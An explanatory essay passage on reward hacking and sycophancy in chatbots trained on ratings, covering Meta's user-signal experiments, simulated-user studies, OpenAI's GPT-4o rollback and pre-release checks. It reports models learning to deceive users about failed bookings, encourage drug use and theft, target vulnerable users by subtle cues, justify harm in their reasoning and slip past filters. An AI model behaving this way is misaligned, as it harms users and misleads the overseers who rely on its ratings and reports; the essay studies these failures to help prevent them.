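But the true score doesn't always rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under conditions that include best-of-n sampling, the true score changes direction at most once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on how the reward model's errors are spread across responses. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that overrated every response by the same amount would do no harm, because it would still rank them correctly.

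Khalaf and colleagues also developed a method that finds the turning point, so that a developer can stop there. The method needs true scores for a sample of responses. A company could get true scores for accuracy by paying experts to check the answers, but they are much harder to get for wellbeing.

Companies can also collect fresh judgments and retrain the reward model as the chat model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining in simulations and found that it reduced overoptimisation but never eliminated it, with the gains beginning to level off after three rounds.

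The newest result concerns how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model of preference training,

gain in true score ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of all possible responses that would suit a particular prompt, and σ the spread of true quality among responses. If p is 1% and M is 10,000, the logarithm is 5.3 and the gain can't exceed 3.3σ. Setting K above 5.3 can't raise that limit and risks letting the model exploit errors. A million comparisons, a hundred times as many, would raise the limit by only 37%, to 4.5σ.

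Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller reward models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(ln M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gains. It fitted far better than a straight line, although a curve based on ln M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. They haven't tested the prediction with human preferences. More data on approval also wouldn't have prevented the harm in the agreeableness example, because the company already measured approval perfectly.

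### Meta's experience with user signals

Most of these experiments used artificial raters, but Nie and colleagues describe what happened when Meta trained its AI characters for real users. They tried five signals: whether the user continued the conversation, added a heart, gave a thumbs-up, gave a thumbs-down or wrote a comment. For most of these, they trained a model to predict whether a response would produce the signal. Predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-ups were the most reliable, and both correlated well with the reward model trained on paid annotators' choices. But they concluded that none of the signals was fit to use directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, because of four biases.

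- **Delayed feedback.** Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer. The prediction model therefore preferred long answers to useful questions.
- **Ending bias.** Thumbs-ups tended to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Rewarding them encouraged the kind of sycophancy for which OpenAI had withdrawn its update.
- **Different rates for different uses.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. The prediction model could score well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the response.
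- **Earlier turns.** The prediction model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest response.

All four are mainly causal problems. Something other than the quality of the response affected both the features of the conversation and the user's reaction, and the prediction model learned the association. A chat model trained on these scores might ask fewer questions, flatter more, or steer people towards conversations that tend to get a thumbs-up.

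Version 12 of the model, released in November 2024, showed that the main reward model could mislead Meta as well. Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's response higher than the previous version's. They did this for prompts from ordinary users and for internal traffic, the prompts from Meta's staff and contractors. A/B tests then measured breadth and depth of engagement.

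| Version | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic, but on internal traffic it looked worse than its predecessor. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the true fall may have been very small. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had moved the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable, which is extremal Goodhart. They capped later win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large difference between the two kinds of traffic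 as a warning.

The evidence for the 65% ceiling is weaker than Meta suggests. Meta writes that versions 13 to 15 stayed below it, but its results show that version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well. The difference between the two win rates may be a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and only 11 for version 14. But version 12 is the only failure, so Meta can't be sure of either rule.

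Other results support the view that a reward model goes out of date. The one trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices between ready-made responses 72.5% of the time for the latest batch in its training data, but only 56–58% of the time for the next three batches. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, its accuracy on later batches was about 50%, no better than chance. Some of that drop may reflect changes in the product or in what annotators saw, not only in the model. In a separate A/B test, training on prompts from the latest version's conversations raised depth by 10.6% over training on older prompts.

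A model can also pick up bad habits from its training prompts. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The researchers had to clean up the training prompts as well as the reward.

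Nie and colleagues state openly that Meta's goal throughout was engagement, and they report no measure of users' wellbeing. The engagement results, including the fall in depth for version 12, are therefore not evidence that the characters helped or harmed people. If a lonely user turned down a friend's invitation so they could spend the evening talking to a character, Meta's A/B test would record an improvement.

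## When the model influences the people who rate it

A chatbot talks to the person who will rate it, and its words can change that person's beliefs, mood or wants. Training on ratings reinforces any such influence that raises the score, whether or not the user is better off.

The simplest way for a chatbot to raise its rating without helping the user is to hide facts. If a flight booking fails and the chatbot reports that it went through, a user who can't see the error will be pleased until she gets to the airport and learns that she has no booking.

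A chatbot can also exploit a user's weakness, such as guilt, loneliness or too much trust. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment that tested five kinds of manipulative reply to users who had just said goodbye. All five kept people chatting longer than the control reply did, measured in seconds, messages or words. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words in every case, so a company that measured engagement would have counted annoyed users as a success.

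Finally, a chatbot can change what a user wants, which changes the standard she judges it by. Over several weeks, it might persuade the woman writing to her brother that he isn't worth the trouble. She would stop wanting a reconciliation and could sincerely give the chatbot five stars for its advice.

### Training on simulated thumbs

In November 2024, Williams and colleagues showed that training a model on user feedback can teach it to deceive users and exploit their weaknesses. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations and fewer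 like those in the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings levelled off. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs data because it learns from separate good and bad examples.

They built four settings, in each of which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than an honest one.

| Setting | Why ratings could reward harm | What the model learned to do |
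|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Users tempted by gambling, drugs or theft liked encouragement | Encourage them and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | Users disliked hearing about errors, and couldn't see them | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | Users who went ahead had a good experience and then gave higher ratings | Play down the risks so that more users went ahead |
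| Political questions | Users liked agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming. They distinguish it from tampering, in which a system changes users more deeply, for example by altering their values. Their experiment therefore provides much more evidence about the first two kinds of influence than about the third.

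### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people would disapprove of a therapist recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most simulated users gave harmful encouragement poor ratings. The model saw background notes on each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes described the susceptible minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent.

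Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this behaviour because it earns the highest average rating, even if the margin is small. Suppose, for example, that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and candour 3, and everyone else does the reverse. A chatbot that encourages everyone averages 3.12, one that is candid with everyone averages 8.88, and one that encourages only the susceptible 2% averages 9.

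The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other cues. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. With equal numbers of each, the model learned to target users by favourite colour, and faster than with the original notes. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users. It also did so in 20% of conversations with the others, who had never rewarded harmful behaviour, because it misidentified them as susceptible.

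This sort of targeting is hard to detect from an average. Of 10,000 users, 200 belong to the 2% group. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to all 200 and to nobody else, its overall rate of harmful advice is 2%. A chatbot that gives harmful advice to a random 2% of its users has the same rate, but it harms only about four of the 200. The approval rate is misleading. If approval among the 200 rose from 50% to 95% because they enjoyed the encouragement, approval across all users would rise by 0.9 percentage points, and the company would record an improvement.

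Separate figures for each group would expose the problem only if the company knew which groups to compare, and few companies would think to check users who like red.

### Why the tests and remedies failed

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions that come with a hint about what the user believes. In another, it comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics that the user claims to like, dislike or have written. The toxicity test checks how the model completes unfinished sentences. Scores often hardly changed, even for models trained only with susceptible users. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original.

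None of these tests includes a troubled user who wants permission to do something harmful, so they never trigger the behaviour. The behaviour carried over to new topics within each setting and sometimes to other settings. For instance, a model trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings. Another language model, given conversations like those used in training, could detect the more blatant harm but often missed subtle steering. Outside testers usually don't have such conversations anyway.

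The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's good. In one case it wrote that a man three days off methamphetamine needed a small dose to keep his job. Monitoring the reasoning for signs of malice would have turned up little. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of the model's intentions, good or bad.

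They then tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training, which shows a model examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the harm in the therapy setting fell only slightly. But the models scored better on the standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter mostly let these replies through, although it had been instructed to treat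 hiding an error from the user as deception.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and risky-advice settings, it missed subtle steering, and training then favoured whatever it missed. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the remaining borderline ones were enough to teach the model to be harmful. A better filter would help in the first case. In the second, the developer would also need to stop rewarding replies that are only slightly too encouraging, which are much harder to define.

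### Small models and invented users

Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024, but Williams and colleagues found the same problems in three versions of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A different training method gave similar results, and they expect stronger methods to make manipulation more effective. Their attempts to optimise over conversations of up to ten turns didn't produce notably more harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

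The more serious objection is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies. They also made the booking tool fail every time and gave users who took risks a good experience. They concede that parts of this are unrealistic, and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. Their main defence is the 2% result, which requires only a few real users to rate this way. They add that an experiment with real vulnerable people would be expensive and ethically difficult. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which ordinary RLHF taught models to mislead real human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct.

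This defence is valid but limited. The experiment shows that training will produce a model that exploits such users if they exist and the model can recognise them. It does not estimate how many there are, and users who reward encouragement to take methamphetamine may make up far less than 2% of users. Milder cases, such as people who want to hear that they were right in a quarrel, are surely common.

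Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this milder case in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. Their simulated users talked through personal troubles with a model, which was rewarded for how good the user felt at the end. In the standard version of this training environment, about a quarter of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the researchers varied that share from none to half. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

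The original model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training without any validation-seeking users left that figure almost unchanged, but each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by three to four points. The model had no way to identify which users wanted validation, so it became more likely to side with any user. It could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't, but its threshold for taking a poster's side was lower.

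Asking for honesty made little difference. When validation-seekers made up a quarter or half of the raters in training, false reassurance rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no such request. The woman writing to her brother might ask for a frank opinion and still get an answer influenced by other people's wish for comfort.

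When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model targeted those seeking validation, much as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It took their side at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with everyone else. The harm therefore seems to fall on a few people when cues are visible, and to reach everyone in a milder form when goals are hidden. It is less clear how informative a cue must be. In Zhang and colleagues' single attempt, a meaningless label for each type of user didn't lead to targeting, but in the earlier experiment a favourite colour was enough.

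Standard tests did not detect this change either. Zhang and colleagues also examined six publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of them reassured posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty more often than the models they were built from did. Those models differ from their originals in other ways, so the mix of users may not be the cause. The main experiment is also limited, because it used a 7-billion-parameter model and simulated users.

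### Evidence from larger models and real people

The closest test with real users is Meta's training on hearts, which used a 70-billion-parameter model. Han and colleagues found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may be emotionally exposed. Both versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model also gave some justified refusals lower scores, and an attempt to filter out such examples barely helped. But a friendlier tone would explain the increases in hearts without any manipulation, and Han and colleagues report no comparison between vulnerable users and others.

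Recent commercial models can use a customer's disclosed weakness against them when told to promote a particular option. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they recorded which of two options a model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

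Of the 14 models that promoted the option they had been given, 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. To measure this, the researchers compared each message with a matched one in which the customer was calm or had plenty of money. Under a plain instruction to promote an option, money worries raised the rate of exploitative replies across nine open models by an average of 10.4 percentage points more than the matched message did. For the newest Gemini model tested, the figure was 21.6 points.

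Two newer OpenAI models showed no significant tendency of this kind. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the assigned option in about 2% of replies at most, and GPT-5.4-mini sometimes advised customers who were short of money against buying what it was supposed to sell. Making models more capable therefore doesn't inevitably lead them to exploit vulnerable customers. These models were following instructions, so the study can't show whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have taught them the same behaviour.

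Some models are more compliant with distressed users even without a sales goal. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared how strongly six commercial models endorsed premature decisions. The average score rose from 27.9 when users wrote neutrally to 41.8 when they expressed distress, although Claude Opus showed no significant change.

People's ratings are less likely to correct such influence if people don't notice it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI advisers: a neutral one, one with a hidden aim, or one with a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics. Each participant considered hypothetical problems with one good option and three harmful ones. In emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict, participants switched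 to a harmful option in 42% of cases after talking to the adviser with only a hidden aim, compared with 13% after talking to the neutral one. Adding the list of tactics made little further difference.

Yet 86% of participants called the adviser with the hidden aim helpful for emotional problems, compared with 87% for the neutral adviser. A company relying on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. Participants were more alert about money, where 87% found the adviser with the hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, and some said they suspected a motive. The choices were hypothetical and the researchers excluded people at risk of distress, so the results may not apply to the users who most need protection.

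Counting manipulative-sounding replies would also be a poor way to measure the harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured both the tactics models used and their effects on 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary of the results, how often a model attempts manipulation doesn't reliably predict how well the manipulation works.

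### Which self should judge

All these examples assume that someone can say what would have been good for the user. That is much harder to say when the system changes what the user wants. Adaptive preferences, which form when a person's circumstances reshape her wants, raise a similar difficulty, but here the cause may be the system she is rating.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Let θₜ be a person's state of mind at step t, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let aₜ be the AI's action at that step. R(θ, a) is the value that a person in state θ places on action a. The AI's actions can change θ, so a developer who wants to add up the values over time must choose which state of mind to use when evaluating each action.

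| Who judges | Total to maximise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The self at each moment | Σ R(θₜ, aₜ) | The AI changes people into ones who are easier to please |
| The earlier self | Σ R(θ₀, aₜ) | The AI holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
| The later self | Σ R(θ_end, aₜ) | Any change is acceptable if the person ends up approving of it |

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now values each showing at −100, but as a believer he would value it at +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. If each showing is scored by the values Bob holds at the time, three showings score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI should convert him. If every showing is scored by his later values, even one scores 100, because the believer approves of his own conversion. The AI should leave him alone only if every showing is scored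 by his original values.

Recommender systems trained on clicks roughly optimise for the preferences a user has at each moment. Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to optimising for the preferences a person has afterwards, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation works in much the same way.

Serving the earlier self also causes problems, though it looks like the safe choice. If Bob already believes the theories when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing them to him. If he begins to doubt them, it will try to restore his belief. The earlier self can also want a change that the person comes to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An AI that served his original ambition would push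 him into poetry and keep him there.

Making the AI less far-sighted is only a partial solution. An AI that looked one step ahead wouldn't convert Bob under the first rule, because the benefit comes later. But it might show people clickbait, which pleases them now but loses their trust later. An AI that looked further ahead would foresee that loss. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find none that avoids both harmful influence and excessive caution. The most cautious rule allows the AI to act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would consider the result at least as good as having no AI, so the AI does nothing in Bob's case.

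Doing nothing is hard to defend as a general policy, since teachers and therapists often change people for the better. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's example can seem welcome if the story changes but the numbers stay the same, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which changes are legitimate. They also assume that a developer knows how a person in each state of mind would judge everything. The real problem is harder because developers don't know this. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, without an agreed theory of how to do it.

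Real users may already be changing in smaller ways. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Their sense of how competent, useful and close to them the chatbot was changed over that time, more because of repeated contact than because it had personal information about them. Asking it for advice could also affect their stated willingness to ask other people. Five days is too short to show a lasting change in anyone's values, but a rating on the fifth day comes from a person slightly changed by the earlier conversations.

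Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out people's direct preferences about how they change. This omission matters in the case of the woman and her brother. She might be glad to have given up on him if the chatbot had helped her reread his old letters and she had seen how he treated her. She would probably object if she had given up because the chatbot praised her every time she complained about him. Her wishes at the start and her rating at the end could be the same in both cases.

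## Checking for distortion before a release

A review before release can still stop a model that has learned to please raters at users' expense. The decision is hard when the model's ratings are good but some evidence from other sources is worrying. OpenAI faced such a decision in April 2025 and later described it in unusual detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested many small changes to GPT-4o's training separately, then combined the promising ones into a single candidate model. The changes involved user feedback, fresher data and memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats). One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

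OpenAI recounts that the candidate model's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But some of the experienced employees who tried it by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had told these testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the review. Staff decided to go with the users' reactions despite the testers' unease.

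The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the model uncritically praising almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

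### Facts and early assessments

OpenAI published two accounts of the failure, the second more tentative than the first. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this had made the model overly supportive. In the longer account of 2 May, OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift worse. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

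OpenAI knew first-hand what went into the update, what the test results were, what the testers said and why it launched the update. But the causal explanation is a plausible guess. Retraining the model without the thumbs reward and comparing the two versions would have tested it directly, but OpenAI reports no such test in either account.

The guess fits how combined rewards work. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.4 points below a candid one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's relative score by 0.15 points. Any one change leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.25 points, so testing each change separately reveals little wrong. All three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05 points, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common. A company that tests its changes one at a time can miss this, which is a good reason to repeat the whole review on the combined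 model.

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer volunteers an early trial, and describe the known limitations of even small updates. In its April statement, it had said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The list of changes it published three days later includes no delayed survey or other way of measuring long-term satisfaction.

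### Six checks and their limits

The easiest check is a second measure that was not used in training. It can show that ratings rose at the expense of something else, as when Meta's helpfulness score fell while hearts rose. It works only if its errors differ from those of the ratings. Graders may reward long answers, for example, just as users do. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, corrects for this on a test of medical answers for clinicians by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

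A company can also make a second measure less reliable without training on it. If engineers score many candidates on it and keep the highest scorer, they select for errors that happened to raise its score, so they should score that candidate again on new questions.

Next, the developer can compare the model's results on prompts like those used in training with its results on new ones. A large gap suggests that the model has learned the peculiarities of familiar prompts. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that the model is free of distortion, because a model that flatters users equally on both sets would show no gap either. Meta began watching for such a gap, and capped its win rates, only after one version had failed.

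Fresh prompts also need to resemble real use, which usually includes earlier conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversation context from 38 users. The models tended to agree with the user more when they had that context. Summaries of the user stored in memory had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even invented context raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A company that tests only isolated questions would miss these increases.

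The developer should then break the results down by topic and by group, since an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Sample size is the main obstacle. If an A/B test has 10,000 users in each arm and 2% of them are vulnerable, there are only 200 vulnerable users per arm. For an outcome that affects about half of them, the difference between the arms has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Reducing that to about 1.4 points would take 10,000 vulnerable users in each arm, or a million users altogether. Checking many groups also produces false positives. With 40 groups and the usual 5% threshold, about two will show a difference between the arms by chance even if the update affects no one.

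Experts who talk with a model before its release can find problems that nobody thought to measure. In the review of GPT-4o, only the expert testers gave any warning, and they did so without a definition of what they had noticed. But testers see few conversations, so they can easily miss rare problems. If a serious problem occurs once in 1,300 conversations, roughly the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for false beliefs, a tester who holds 50 ordinary conversations has about a 4% chance of seeing it. Testers therefore need to seek out situations where harm is likely, such as a user who wants approval for a rash decision. They should also write down their verdicts before seeing the A/B results, because it is hard to maintain a vague concern after learning that users are delighted with the model.

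Following up with users later can detect harm they didn't notice at first. A company might ask a random sample of users two weeks after a conversation whether they acted on the advice and whether they regret it. This takes time, and many people won't reply. Detecting a gradual loss of skill or a growing dependence requires a trial longer than two weeks. Follow-up also can't reveal a false belief that the user still holds.

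Finally, the developer can write a stopping rule in advance, stating which results will block the release, how much data it will collect and when it will look at them. If there is no real difference, a company that checks an A/B test five times and stops as soon as a result passes the 5% significance threshold has about a 14% chance of reporting one. A rule set in advance also makes it harder to find fault with a result just because it is unwelcome. But it can't block a release over a problem that the tests don't measure. A rule written for GPT-4o in early April 2025, using the tests OpenAI then had, might well have allowed the launch. OpenAI later promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, which covers that gap but leaves more to judgement, because the promise doesn't specify how many testers must be uneasy.

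### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company compares a new version of its chatbot with the old one. All the figures here are invented. The independent test measures how often the chatbot points out a serious flaw in a user's plan, using 1,000 fresh prompts for each version.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (10,000 ratings per version) | 80% | 84% | +4 | ±1.1 |
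| Regret after two weeks (2,000 replies per version) | 5% | 8% | +3 | ±1.5 |
| Independent test | 74% | 72% | −2 | ±3.9 |

Before the trial, the company wrote that it would release the new version only if approval didn't fall, regret didn't rise by more than one point and the score on an independent test didn't fall by more than three. The new version meets the approval condition but fails the one for regret, because the whole plausible range for the rise, 1.5 to 4.5 points, is above the limit. The independent test is inconclusive, since the true change could be anything from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 1.9. Using 10,000 prompts per version would reduce the margin of error to 1.2 points. The company shouldn't release this version yet, because it has failed one condition and hasn't been shown to meet another.

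A four-point gain in approvals can't be weighed directly against a three-point rise in regrets, because the two are not in the same unit, but without the rule someone would probably argue that the gain outweighs the loss. Among 10,000 users who each ask for advice once, the new version would produce 400 more approvals and 300 more regrets. It does more good than harm only if a regret does less than one and a third times as much harm as an approval does good. That seems unlikely, since a thumbs-up may mean a moment's pleasure, while a regret may mean an angry letter that someone can't take back.

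The survey may overstate regret. If people with regrets are twice as likely to answer it, the true rates are about 2.6% and 4.2%, and the rise is 1.6 points, with a range that includes the company's limit. Regret could also rise simply because a more useful chatbot leads more people to act, and some actions turn out badly. The company should therefore survey a random sample of everyone who received each version, whether or not they acted, and ask what went wrong.

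A breakdown by topic would help the company decide what to do next. If a fifth of users asked about relationships and the whole increase in regret came from them, regret in that group rose by 15 points. The company could keep the old version for those conversations, or retrain without the thumbs reward and run the trial again. If it had not asked about regret, it would have seen a clear rise in approval and a small, uncertain fall on one test. OpenAI had similar evidence when it launched the GPT-4o update.

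### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

Developers now measure sycophancy and publish some of the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores for replies in conversations that resembled real ones. Lower scores are better, and GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy in a random sample of the main GPT-5 model's replies was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

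OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. That is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it means the offline test was not the independent check described above. The model may have learned to avoid whatever the grader scored as sycophantic. OpenAI doesn't say whether a different grader produced the published scores. The fall on live traffic is better evidence because the prompts came from real users, but it could also miss flattery that the grader doesn't detect.

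Tests for emotional harm followed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, compliance with the company's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis, from 77% to 91% on suicide and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI's standard pre-release review has covered mental health and emotional reliance.

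These percentages don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. OpenAI says its offline tests are close to a worst case, often long conversations seeded with bad replies from earlier models, while live measurement shows how common a problem is. By September 2026, it had replaced some fixed conversations with simulated users who respond to whatever the model writes, so a conversation can go wrong gradually. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI also takes real conversations in which users flagged a factual error and checks whether the new model repeats it. A thumbs-down seems safer as a source of tests than as a reward, because it only has to point to a fault that someone can then verify.

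Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a broader audit. One AI model plays the user, and sometimes simulates tools, in about 4,100 sessions with the model under test. A judge model scores each session on several dozen qualities, including encouragement of delusions and sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition.

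Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models, but it was also less warm than Mythos 5 and more of a "wet blanket", Anthropic's term for a discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 5, which was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more wet-blanket replies. Reducing sycophancy can evidently reduce warmth too, so a company that tests for only one of them may overcorrect. Less flattery also doesn't guarantee more honesty. In a separate test, when a system prompt instructed it to, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to assert things it had indicated were false.

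Anthropic acknowledges that most of the audit's sessions are in English, that its scenarios don't match real use, and that its coverage of very long conversations is limited. The judge was an earlier Claude model, which might apply some of the same standards as the tested model for what counts as too much praise.

Evidence from outside the companies is less encouraging. Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider on a Stanford University study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three grew worse, including sycophancy. This needn't contradict the companies' figures, which compare each new model with one or two predecessors on the company's own prompts. It does suggest that good results on those prompts aren't enough to show that sycophancy has declined.

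### Protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o

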